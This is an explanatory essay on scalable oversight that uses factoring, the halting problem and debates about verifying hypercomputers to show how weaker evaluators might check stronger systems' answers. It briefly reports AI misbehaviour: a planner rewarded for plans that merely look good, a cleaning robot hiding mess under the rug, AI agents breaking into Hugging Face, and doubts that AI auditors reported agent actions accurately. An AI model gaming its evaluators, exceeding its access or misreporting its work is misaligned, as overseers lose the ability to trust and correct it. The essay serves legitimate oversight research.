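# Scalable oversight: checking answers from AI systems stronger than their evaluators

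## What it means to check an answer one could not have produced

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how to evaluate AI systems reliably as they become more capable than their evaluators. An evaluator is the person, program or weaker AI system that decides whether to accept an answer, often one it could not have found itself. This decision is harder for some requests than others. An evaluator can check a stronger system's factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, but a recommended research strategy is harder to check.

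Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers whose product it is, which is very hard for large numbers. RSA-260, one of the RSA series of challenge numbers, has 260 digits and is the product of two large primes. Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored it, and John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. Lu said he had used "good old pencil and paper", which Hall openly doubted in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* Anyone can check the factors without knowing how Lu found them, by multiplying them and comparing the product with RSA-260. Multiplying two 130-digit numbers by the school method takes 16,900 one-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored a larger number, RSA-896, using the company's AI model Claude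 and some idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Those factors can also be checked by multiplying them.

An evaluator who multiplies the factors certifies the answer, meaning she establishes that it is correct without relying on the honesty or skill of whoever gave it. If the question were only whether RSA-260 is composite (a product of smaller numbers), the answer would be "yes", and one factor would serve as the certificate, the extra information that makes an answer easier to check. The specification, which is the exact statement of what counts as correct, is easy to get slightly wrong. If it requires only two whole numbers whose product is RSA-260, then 1 and RSA-260 will pass. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022) rules this out by requiring that a factor b of a satisfy 1 < b < a. If the factors must be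 prime, the evaluator also has to test that each one is, which fast algorithms can do.

A check is sound if it accepts no wrong answer, or accepts one only with a small known probability. It is complete if it accepts every correct answer that comes with proper support. Soundness alone doesn't make a check useful, since a check that rejects everything is sound. For a product of two numbers, redoing the multiplication in full is both sound and complete. Casting out nines, an old bookkeeping shortcut that compares digit sums, is complete but unsound. For 83 × 97, it accepts the correct answer, 8,051, but also 8,501, which has two digits swapped.

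Some ordinary software already works this way. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that take an input x and return both an output y and a witness w, which a small separate checker then examines. If the checker accepts, the user can rely on y even if the main program has bugs. If it rejects, she learns only that either y is wrong or w fails to prove it. She also has to trust the checker, but the one in the paper's example fits on one page, which is short enough to prove formally that it accepts exactly the valid witnesses.

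Nothing comparable exists for the research strategy. Nobody can specify a good strategy in terms that a third party could apply mechanically, and results arrive years later, only for the strategy the laboratory followed. The system can supply reasons that look like a certificate, but the evaluator has to weigh them with the same judgment that was too weak to produce the strategy. Paul Christiano described the danger in an early essay, Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, with a party planner whose user rewards it for good plans. Once the planner is much better at parties than the user, the rewards push it toward plans that look good to the user, whether or not the party would be any good. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* calls having humans think about conceptual research a "comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation". Asking several AI systems and counting votes may help less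 than it would with people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' data and training processes may make their outputs more correlated than those of human researchers, so they would tend to share their mistakes.

### This answer, or this system

Evidence that a system is reliable can be poor evidence that a particular answer is correct, and vice versa. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, makes this distinction for computer programs. A checker takes a possibly buggy program and one input, and checks whether the program is right on that input. A self-tester checks whether the program is right on a random input. Suppose a system has answered 990 of 1,000 test questions correctly. An evaluator then has good reason to expect about one error in a hundred on similar questions, but she can't use the score to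 identify which answer is wrong, and she learns little from it about questions unlike those in the test. Conversely, a factorization can be correct even if its source is dishonest.

In special cases, an evaluator can turn reliability on average into confidence about a single answer. CORDIS also describes self-correctors, which do this for programs that are usually right on random inputs. For example, multiplication by a fixed number modulo a prime is a function f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the evaluator picks r at random, asks the program for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. Each query by itself is a random input, so if the program errs on one input in a hundred, the difference is wrong at most two times in a hundred. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the majority answer reduces the risk further. The method requires an exact equation relating the hard case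 to random ones, which research strategies don't have.

The phrase "case by case" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean that the evaluator tests each answer separately and infers nothing from the system's general reliability. It can also mean that each kind of question needs its own method of checking, which someone has to invent. Factoring is case by case only in the first sense. RSA-260 and RSA-896 each need a separate multiplication, but multiplication is a uniform method, meaning one fixed procedure that settles every question of the kind. Mathematicians showed in the 1930s that some kinds of question have no uniform method.

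### Programs that stop and programs that do not

The argument depends on a precise definition of a program. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one cell and looks up its state and the symbol in a finite table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. That table is the machine's program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains that this simple machine matters because every other precise definition of computation from that period turned out to be equivalent to it, and because a single "universal" Turing machine can run any other's program. Since each table is a finite string of symbols, one can also list all programs in order and number them.

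The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No program does this correctly in all cases, and the proof is short.

Suppose somebody had written a program H that always finishes and always answers correctly whether program n halts when its input is its own number, n. They could use H to build another program, D, which runs H on its input n, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "never halts". D is a program, so it has a number in the list, say d. When D runs on d, it does the opposite of what H outputs for d, so H is wrong whichever answer it gives. Therefore H cannot exist.

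The proof rules out a single program that handles every case. It leaves open that people might settle any particular case, using different methods for different cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that, in state 17 and reading a 1, writes a 1, stays where it is and remains in state 17. A glance at the table shows that it will never stop. Another example is a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could tell whether that machine halts. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it does not, and Anthropic released a complete computer-checked proof in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which Claude wrote largely autonomously over 11 days. Both machines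 run forever, but the method that establishes this for one is no help with the other, so they have to be settled "case by case" in the stronger meaning.

The two possible answers to a halting question also differ in how they can be checked. "It halts" has a natural certificate, the number of steps the program takes. The evaluator runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it stops, and this check is both sound and complete. Running the program can't confirm "It never halts" in the same way, because a program that has run for a million steps may stop at the next one.

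No mechanical check that accepts only true claims of "never halts" can accept all of them, whatever certificates come with them. Suppose a check always finished, rejected every false claim, and accepted every true one when given the right certificate. Then anyone could solve the halting problem by alternating between running the program for one more step and trying the next string in a list of all possible certificates. Eventually either the program would stop or a certificate would pass. This procedure would be the program H, which cannot exist. So even an oracle, Turing's imagined component that answers such questions by unspecified means, could not back all its answers with certificates of one fixed kind.

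### Certificates short enough to use

A certificate can exist but take too long to check. If a program halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, no evaluator can run it to the end. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a check is therefore usually required to run in polynomial time. This means that, for some fixed number k, it needs at most nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. This standard only approximates what is practical. Stephen Cook points out that an algorithm needing n¹⁰⁰ steps is hopeless even when n is 10, but he defends the view that polynomial time corresponds to practical feasibility for natural problems.

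P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checked certificates. In Cook's definition, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test R and a number k such that the answer for an input w is "yes" exactly when R(w, y) is true for some certificate y no longer than |w|ᵏ, where |w| is the length of w. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes the contrast as "easy to find" against "easy to check". Most complexity theorists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

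The definition does not require no-answers to have certificates. One example is the question of whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. If the answer is yes, that assignment is a certificate, and an evaluator can check it by substituting the values. If the answer is no, the obvious support is a table of every assignment, which for 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. Most researchers doubt that short certificates for these no-answers exist in general. In factoring, no-answers also have short certificates. For example, 8,051 has no divisor greater than 1 and smaller than 50, and its complete prime factorization, 83 × 97, certifies this.

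Factoring is only assumed to be hard, and news about AI has cast some doubt on that assumption. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported unconfirmed talk that a leading AI company had found a much faster method. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December US cybersecurity officials said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though without an immediate and widespread threat. A faster method would not change the check, because multiplying the factors confirms them however quickly they were found. Certifying that a system is secure is much harder, because it would take a proof covering every possible attack. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, relied on expert judgment when it assessed the results that Anthropic had reported and declared itself still confident in its newer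 encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

If P = NP, Cook writes, computers could find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, because formal proofs are easy to recognize. For airplane wings, physical theories or music, he adds, everything would depend on having "an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result". *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies this idea to AI training. It compares a human who judges an answer directly to a polynomial-time checker, which can handle only questions in NP, and proposes debate between two AI systems as a way to reach questions beyond NP.

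### Where the term came from

"Scalable oversight" originally referred to evaluators who could judge a system's work but lacked the time to do so thoroughly, rather than to evaluators weaker than the system. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's true objective might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail. Because no one has that much time for every training example, the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper's main remedy is to train the robot on a small number of thorough evaluations and let it learn which quick signals predict them.

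Christiano's essay used "scalable" with a different emphasis, for techniques that keep working as AI systems become more capable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still listed both difficulties, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what humans have to evaluate. By 2026 the stronger meaning was standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research into how less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones, and cautions that the known techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

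Bowman and colleagues also needed a way to study the problem before such systems existed. They used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. In the trial run, an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either 100 multiple-choice exam questions or 100 questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words each. For the stories, a five-minute limit kept them from reading the full text. Participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

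The sample was tiny, with four people counted for each task after the researchers excluded one in each group who did better unaided than the model. The experiment also measured only how often a human and a model working together were right. A participant still could not certify any one of her answers, and only the researchers, who held the answer key, knew which were wrong.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described scalable oversight as mostly theoretical so far, but said this might soon change because models were already generating vast amounts of code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".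 They think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to check. If they are right, the 2016 shortage of human review has returned on a much larger scale, before anyone has solved the later problem of checking work that is too difficult for experts. They know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

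After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the independent evaluator METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI systems for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and still had doubts afterward about whether those systems had accurately reported what the agents did.

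Specialists disagree sharply about how far better methods could go. At a conference in August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signaled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

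## A box that claims to solve the halting problem

In 1939, three years after he described his machines, Turing imagined adding an oracle to them. An oracle machine has the usual tape and finite table of instructions, plus a special state for asking yes-or-no questions. The machine writes a question on a marked stretch of tape and enters that state. It then moves into one of two other states, depending on the true answer, and continues as before. Turing did not explain where the answer comes from, except to say that the oracle could not itself be a machine. The usual modern example is an oracle that answers whether a given program halts, though Turing's own answered a different family of questions about whole numbers. A machine with a halting oracle could have settled Fermat's Last Theorem at once by asking whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever halts.

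The proof that no program solves the halting problem does not rule out this oracle. In that proof, D does the opposite of what H outputs, and D counts as a program only because H is one. A machine that consults an oracle is not a program in the 1936 sense, so it has no number in the list and the oracle never has to answer questions about it. In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, Ord and Kieu make the general point that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can carry out this reversal on machines of its own type.

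Suppose somebody delivers a sealed box with a keyboard and a printer. The user types in a program and its input, and the box prints "halts" or "never halts". In a 1958 textbook, the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out such a delivery, and Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, takes up his suggestion that the donors might be extraterrestrial visitors. If the box is always right, it is a hypercomputer, a device that computes something no Turing machine can. Philosophers of computing use the term "verification problem" for the question of how anyone could find this out.

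### Finitely many answers

Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines the unveiling of the first hypercomputer. Its engineers guarantee that the numbers it prints form an infinite sequence no Turing machine could produce. However long the audience stays, it sees only finitely many numbers, and any finite list is the start of infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many non-computable ones. Chow (2004), in a mailing-list post titled *The Myth of Hypercomputation* after an earlier article by Davis, reports that the article quotes the logician Dana Scott making essentially the same argument.

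The argument applies to the halting box. Suppose it has answered a million questions, all correctly. An ordinary program that stores those million answers in a table and prints "halts" for every other question would have produced the same record.

A stored table of answers is a far-fetched explanation if the evaluator chose her questions after the box was sealed, because the builder would have had to guess the questions. A more plausible rival explanation is a program that is extremely good at proving things about other programs and goes wrong only on cases its methods can't handle. Vorobey (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, says that in practice nobody could tell the device from a very smart program whose algorithm they didn't know.

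In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (Davis, 2004), Davis wrote that verifying a hypercomputer would be "fraught with difficulty", and that this counts against its usefulness but not its existence.

### What a test set can do

*How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) defines a black box as a set B of triples (x, y, z), where x is an input, y is an output and z is the time the box took, in whole units. The only condition is that every permitted input appears in at least one triple, so the box always responds. The pairs (x, y) form its input-output relation, f_B, and the pairs (x, z) form its computing time, t_B. The box is deterministic if each input has exactly one output and one time.

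A strong hypercomputer is a box whose f_B no Turing machine can compute. A weak one computes something a Turing machine could also compute, but much faster. For example, it might solve in polynomial time a problem that takes every Turing machine exponential time. Even a weak one is hard to confirm, because "polynomial time" is a claim about inputs of every length, and any finite set of timings is bounded by some polynomial.

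For the strong kind, Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the box on a finite set of questions whose answers people already know, preferably with proofs. The set should include both yes and no answers. For halting, it could include the machine that sits in state 17 forever, the Fermat program, and a few programs that stop only after a long run. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that the box is always right, unless it is allowed some rate of error.

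If every answer is right, Leitsch and colleagues would also look at the timing. A program that searches for proofs should take longer when the proofs are more complex. If the box's speed had nothing to do with the complexity of the known proofs, it would be behaving differently from such a program. They regard this difference as an indication, not a verification. The indication is weak because a stored table of answers would also be fast on everything.

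The test set has another weakness, which adding more questions would not fix. It contains only questions that people could settle without the box, but the box is valuable for the questions they couldn't settle. A program with the same proof methods as its examiners would therefore get full marks.

Perhaps, then, the box should supply a proof with each answer. Leitsch and colleagues show that no computable limit on the length of these proofs can work, even for the answer "halts". Take any proof system with a finite alphabet and mechanical rules that proves "x halts" exactly when program x does halt. (In one such system, the proof is a complete record of the run.) Suppose there were a computable function g such that every program x that halts has a proof no longer than g(|x|), where |x| is the length of x. Then anyone could decide whether a given program x halts, as follows:

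1. Compute g(|x|).
2. Write out every string of symbols up to that length. The alphabet is finite, so there are finitely many.
3. Check whether any of these strings is a proof that x halts. If one is, x halts. If none is, x never halts.

This would solve the halting problem, so g cannot exist. Since polynomials are computable functions, no undecidable problem (one that no program answers correctly in every case) has proofs of polynomial length for all its yes-answers. An evaluator might offer to read proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols for a program of length n, or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, but for any computable limit, some program halts and has no proof within that limit.

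Answers of "never halts" are harder to check, because no sound system of mechanical proof can prove all the true ones, however long the proofs. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that people could assert only "heuristic information, nothing more" about such a box. This seems right for the box as a whole, but a mathematician could still verify a single answer if the box printed an ordinary proof that the program runs forever.

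Svozil had speculated earlier that outside observers might be able to check answers only up to about the level of NP. His paper with Leitsch and Schachner describes interactive proofs, in which the evaluator asks the box random questions. These proofs can verify answers to problems well beyond those known to be in NP, but not to the halting problem.

### One program, both answers

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. It is easy to write a program that tries all the combinations in order of size and halts if it finds one that works. Suppose that in 1960 an evaluator had typed this program into the box.

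If the box prints "halts", she asks for the number of steps as a certificate and runs the program for that long. When there are too many steps to run, she can ask for a shorter certificate, in this case the solution itself. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found the solution 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ by computer in 1966. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which anyone can confirm by hand.

If the box prints "never halts", she can still run the program. While it works through the sums smaller than 144⁵, she can't tell whether the box is right. When the program reaches 144⁵, it halts, which proves the box wrong. If she changes the program to look for two positive cubes that add up to a cube, "never halts" is correct, as Euler showed, but she couldn't learn that from running it.

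It matters that she can demand the number of steps, because without it she could not expose a false "halts" by running the program. A box that printed "halts" for every program would be wrong about the cubes, but she would wait forever for that program to stop. Vorobey observes that if the box secretly contains an ordinary program, it must be wrong somewhere, but no general method will find the error by working with the box. To catch every false "halts", she would need to list the programs that never halt, which no program can do. If she had the code, she could build D from it, as in the proof, and so name a question that the program gets wrong.

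A complete step count makes every wrong answer refutable in principle. If the box gives a wrong count, running the program shows the error, and if it wrongly answers "never halts", the program eventually stops. But a real box would have to print the count digit by digit. If the program never halts, a faulty box could print digits forever, and the evaluator would never know whether the count was about to end.

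### The same doubt about ordinary computers

Timothy Chow, a mathematician who was mostly on Davis's side, worried that the argument proved too much, because it also appears to show that nobody can know that an ordinary computer multiplies. All the products the computer has printed so far also fit some other function, possibly a non-computable one, that differs from multiplication at larger numbers.

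One answer is that people can look inside an ordinary computer. Vorobey points out that engineers verify a program by proving its algorithm correct, and that the proof covers all inputs and involves no physics. The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes hypercomputation more seriously than Davis does, agrees in his reply to Davis that verification is a serious problem, but attributes it to the impossibility of tracing the box's computation by hand (Ord, 2004). If the problem came from the finite number of outputs, he says, ordinary computers would have it too.

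A day after his first message, Chow posted his own solution, which was to stop defending the general claim. In *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation* (Chow, 2004), he concedes to the skeptic that no experiment shows which infinite function a computer is computing, but he argues that people only ever use finitely many of its results and can check those. In a further post (Chow, 2004), he gives the example that 34 × 27 = 918 has a finite verification, while the consistency of the usual axioms of mathematics does not. His argument supports checking answers individually, since an evaluator who can test each answer she needs doesn't have to judge the machine as a whole.

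The boundary is less sharp in practice. In a message quoted in *extramathematical notions and the CH* (2013), Chow accepts that some finite proofs are so long that only an advanced machine could go through them. Believing the result may then require trusting physical theory slightly beyond where people have confirmed it, so the knowledge is somewhat uncertain.

The two cases also differ mathematically, even if both machines stay sealed. Suppose an evaluator asks every possible question in turn and writes "accept" or "reject" after each reply, changing her verdict as often as she likes. For a multiplying machine, she can work out each product herself, write "accept" as long as every answer agrees with hers, and write "reject" forever after the first mistake. She can never be sure that an "accept" is final, but in the long run her verdict is correct whether the machine is sound or faulty.

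No mechanical rule can do this for a box that gives only yes-or-no answers about halting. Suppose one could. Given the true answers, it would eventually settle on "accept", say from the 500th answer on. Every other infinite sequence that starts with the same 500 answers would have to draw a "reject" at some later point. An algorithm could then compute whether program 10,000 halts. It would extend the first 500 answers in every possible way, one answer at a time, and drop each sequence as soon as the rule rejects it. Eventually, all remaining sequences long enough to include program 10,000 would give the same answer for it. (If sequences with the wrong answer remained at every length, some infinite false sequence would never be rejected, contrary to the assumption.) That answer would be correct, because the true sequence is never dropped. The same method would work for any program, so it would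 solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same holds if the evaluator records degrees of confidence, because she can count anything above one half as "accept". It also holds for a box that prints step counts one digit at a time. So Chow's comparison with ordinary computers is fair for any finite record. But in the long run, tests can lead an evaluator to the right verdict about multiplication, while no mechanical way of testing can do this for the halting box.

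### Trusting the physics instead

An evaluator who can't tell from the box's answers whether it works might be able to tell from a theory of how it works. Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, thinks this is how people know that ordinary computers work. Physicists would need a theory in which some exactly defined but non-computable quantity can be measured. If the theory passed its experimental tests, it would imply that a particular apparatus computes something non-computable. He mentions the ratio between the half-lives of two kinds of radioactive atom, which an experimenter can measure by counting decays in very large samples, though each extra binary digit multiplies the time required.

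Ord reaches a similar view in *Hypercomputation*. People could check a device against simple cases they can work out themselves, but for the rest they would have to rely on their best physical theory's prediction that the device gives the right output. He adds that this should be no less convincing than a mechanical check, since nobody can trust a checking machine more than the physics behind it. In another message in the exchange (Ord, 2004), he later asked Chow whether he would still refuse the box's answers if people had used it for 1,000 years, the most powerful classical computers had found no errors, and a long-settled physics explained how it worked.

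Ord surveys one design, the accelerated Turing machine, which takes one unit of time for its first step, half a unit for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two units of time. It starts with a 0 in a marked square, simulates the program in question, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. The user reads the square after two units. However, the machine's moving parts would have to travel faster than light or work at distances too small to measure. In *Practical Intractability*, Nayebi (2012) sorts the usual objections to such designs into two kinds: that they need something infinite, and that nobody has explained how to exploit the physics they rely on.

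Even if the design worked, engineers could time only finitely many steps. Chow's longest reply (2004) is based on this limit. A computer that works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius will probably work at 30, but it would be rash to expect it to work at 120. Newtonian mechanics, confirmed at 10, 100 and 1,000 meters per second, is a good guide at 500 and a bad one at arbitrarily high speeds. Ordinary computers depend mostly on safe interpolation, and an experiment can settle any doubts. A halting box would almost certainly depend on a theory being exactly right all the way to infinity, which no experiment can test. This also answers Ord's hypothetical thousand years of success, which would be excellent evidence, but only about the kind of question people had managed to check in that time.

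Vorobey raises a different objection, imagining that the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had received a modern computer in a sealed case. Cauchy could have devised physical theories to explain why its mathematical statements kept turning out true. But Vorobey doubts that he would have accepted these theories as proof that the computer would always be right, because a mathematician would first ask what happens if the physics is wrong.

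Tennant (2004), in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, asks advocates of hypercomputation what a successful argument could be like. It would have to combine general principles with observable facts about the device's design and behavior to conclude "This device is a hypercomputer". Until somebody describes such an argument, he would neither assert nor deny the conclusion, and he suggests that there may be no fact of the matter. In a more moderate response to Tennant (2004), Chow thinks the box's reliability is a factual matter because people could test it on endlessly many questions with known answers. Scientific laws also cover infinitely many cases, and people say they know them after enough successful tests. Shipman has in effect sketched the argument Tennant wants, but its main premise is a theory extended beyond anything people could measure, so it can't give the certainty of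 a proof.

### Asking the box about set theory

Chow's best example concerns ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. He strengthens ZFC with an axiom saying that some enormous infinite set exists. The stronger theory is consistent if it contains no proof of a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so mathematicians who believe this one is consistent rely on less direct evidence, such as long experience without a contradiction. A program can search through all the proofs in the theory and halt if it finds a contradiction. Somebody asks the box whether this program halts, and the box prints "never halts".

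Chow offers three interpretations. The box may have computed the answer, giving people more reason to believe the theory. Alternatively, people who already believed the theory may have watched the box pass a test, giving them more reason to trust the box and the physics behind it. Or they may have learned nothing about either. A skeptic about set theory could add a fourth, that the theory is inconsistent and the experiment has refuted the physics. As Chow (2004) told Shipman, the experiments supporting the physical theory can't exclude this, because they never proved all its predictions correct.

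Elsewhere in the exchange, Chow grants that the box's answer might raise his confidence a little, and a rough calculation shows how. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the theory is consistent and, independently, 50% sure that the box is reliable. Suppose also that an unreliable box is equally likely to give either answer. After seeing "never halts", she should be about 96% sure of the theory and 64% sure of the box, so each has supported the other. But if an unreliable box would print "never halts" whatever the question, she should be about 95% sure of the theory and only 47% sure of the box. How much her confidence in each changes, and whether her trust in the box rises or falls, depends on how she assumes an unreliable box behaves.

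Chow objects that no answer of this sort could give her the kind of confidence she has in 34 × 27 = 918. Another of his posts (Chow, 2004) describes two trivial computers, one that always prints "halts" and one that always gives the opposite answer. One of them is right about whether set theory is consistent, but owning both would not help anyone find out which one.

If the box printed "halts" instead, the evaluator could ask it for the contradiction, which would be a finite derivation from the axioms. If the derivation was short enough to read, mathematicians could check it line by line without trusting the box.

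## Turing and Copeland on new methods of checking

An evaluator who cannot judge the halting box as a whole may still be able to judge its individual answers, though she may need new methods of checking as the questions get harder. Turing described a similar situation in 1936 and came back to it in letters he wrote early in the Second World War. In *The Essential Turing* (2004), the philosopher Jack Copeland reprints the paper and the letters with a commentary. He has also argued for years that machines more powerful than Turing's may be possible.

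### A sequence that outruns every method

The machines in the 1936 paper print the digits of infinite binary sequences, so a machine that works correctly prints digits forever. Turing numbered the machines and defined a sequence he called δ. Its nth digit is 1 if machine n prints infinitely many digits, and 0 if it does not or if no machine has the number n.

For example, a machine might work through the whole numbers and print a 1 for every prime it finds. Its digit in δ is 1, because there are infinitely many primes, as Euclid proved. If the machine prints only for even primes, its digit is 0, because it prints once, for the number 2, and then searches forever. A short proof settles each case, but watching the machines run would not. A machine that has printed a million digits may have just printed its last, and one that has printed nothing for a million steps may print again. This makes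 δ harder to check than the halting problem, where an evaluator can at least confirm the answer "halts" by running the program.

Turing proved that no machine computes δ. Suppose some machine could correctly determine whether any given number belongs to a machine that prints forever. A larger machine could then test 1, 2, 3 and so on, counting the numbers that pass. When the kth number passes, the larger machine simulates the machine with that number until it has k digits, and copies down the kth. It simulates only machines that keep printing, so it prints forever too, and its own number must pass the test. But when it reaches its own number, it has to simulate itself to find its next digit, and the simulated copy has to do the same, and so on without end. It therefore never prints that digit, which contradicts its printing forever, so no machine can perform the test.

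A few pages later, Turing wrote that, "so far as we know at present", people might still be able to calculate any given number of digits of δ, "but not by a uniform process". Once they had enough digits, they would need "an essentially new method" to get more.

By the first claim, Turing must have meant that mathematicians could work out which string of 20 binary digits begins δ. The claim would be trivial if it meant only that some program prints those digits, because one of the 1,048,576 possible strings is the right one and a very short program prints it. The need for new methods follows from his proof. If a mechanical method that never gives a wrong digit eventually supplied every digit, it would compute δ, which is impossible. Every such method therefore has a first digit that it never supplies, and anyone who wants that digit has to get it in some other way.

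### The letters to Newman

Around 1940, Turing corresponded about logic with Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had set him thinking about machines in 1935. In one letter, Turing gave an example of what he called ingenuity. Suppose he wants a formula Q such that, for every x, Q(x) is the same as x(Q(x)). He could test every possible formula in turn, but a bystander might write down the right one and suggest that he try it. In that case, Turing wrote, "there is no need to worry about how the formula is arrived at".

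The check takes one line. Let A be the function that takes v and then u and returns u(v(v, u)), and let Q be A applied to itself. Then Q(x) = A(A, x) = x(A(A, x)) = x(Q(x)). The check is equally good even if the bystander is incompetent or dishonest.

Turing thought of proofs in the same way. Mathematicians hit on a proof and then check it, rather than searching through all possible proofs. If a single system of rules allowed every valid proof, one method of checking would be enough. Gödel had shown that no system does, and Turing concluded that "not one but many methods of checking up are needed".

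Newman seems to have thought that this formal apparatus was about finding proofs that a machine could check. In another letter, Turing asked whether Newman had one fixed machine in mind. If so, there would be some questions people could never answer. Turing preferred to imagine various machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. By choosing a suitable machine, people could bring what is provable as close as they liked to what is true. But the choice "involves intuition", which he considered interchangeable with the intuition a mathematician would need to find the proof directly.

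Turing was also puzzled that Newman distinguished between machines that find proofs and machines that check them. Anyone with a checker can make a finder by giving the checker every possible string of symbols in turn and keeping those that pass. Turing was ignoring time. In practice such a search takes far too long, which is why certificates are useful. But his point still limits what the halting box can do for an evaluator who only ever uses one mechanical checker. The box may save her an enormous amount of work, but it can't certify anything she couldn't have found alone with unlimited time. To certify more, she has to accept another checker.

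He added that turning a finder into a checker is less straightforward, because a finder could work through a proof, discard the steps and present the last line as a proof of itself. A box that prints only "halts" or "never halts" has the same defect.

### A reply to the finite-test objection

Turing's remark on δ is an aside in a discussion of which numbers machines can compute, and his letters are about the purpose of systems of logic. Neither is about sealed boxes, and Turing died in 1954, four years before Davis published the textbook in which he imagined somebody delivering an oracle.

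Still, his remarks support a reply to the objection that finitely many answers can never show that the box is always right. The evaluator can grant this, because she only needs to certify the answer to one question. Each halting question may have a sound method of its own, even though no single mechanical method settles them all.

Chow similarly advised checking the results one by one, but his example was arithmetic, where the method never changes. Turing's remarks extend the idea to questions that keep requiring new methods. The box could help by indicating which answer to try to prove, printing a proof, or even proposing a method nobody had thought of. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the method was sound.

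The reply needs methods that the evaluator has reason to trust before she knows the answer. Otherwise, for any program that never halts, the useless rule "accept 'never halts' for this program" would count as a method because it gives the right result.

Several of Copeland's arguments about other questions bear on this reply. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, he argues that what a machine computes does not depend on what anyone can know about it. He is discussing analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltage. According to one theorem, a Turing machine can always approximate one type of analog computer. The proof assumes that the analog machine cannot distinguish two inputs that differ by less than some fixed amount. Copeland agrees that this assumption holds for any machine a person could operate, but he thinks it has no bearing on what such machines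 can compute in principle. He also considers the assumption unfair, since a Turing machine can distinguish any two finite strings of digits, however long.

By the same reasoning, a box might compute the halting function even if nobody could ever find out that it did. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the verification problem that such boxes are impossible. Davis didn't infer that, and the argument doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to accept the box's output.

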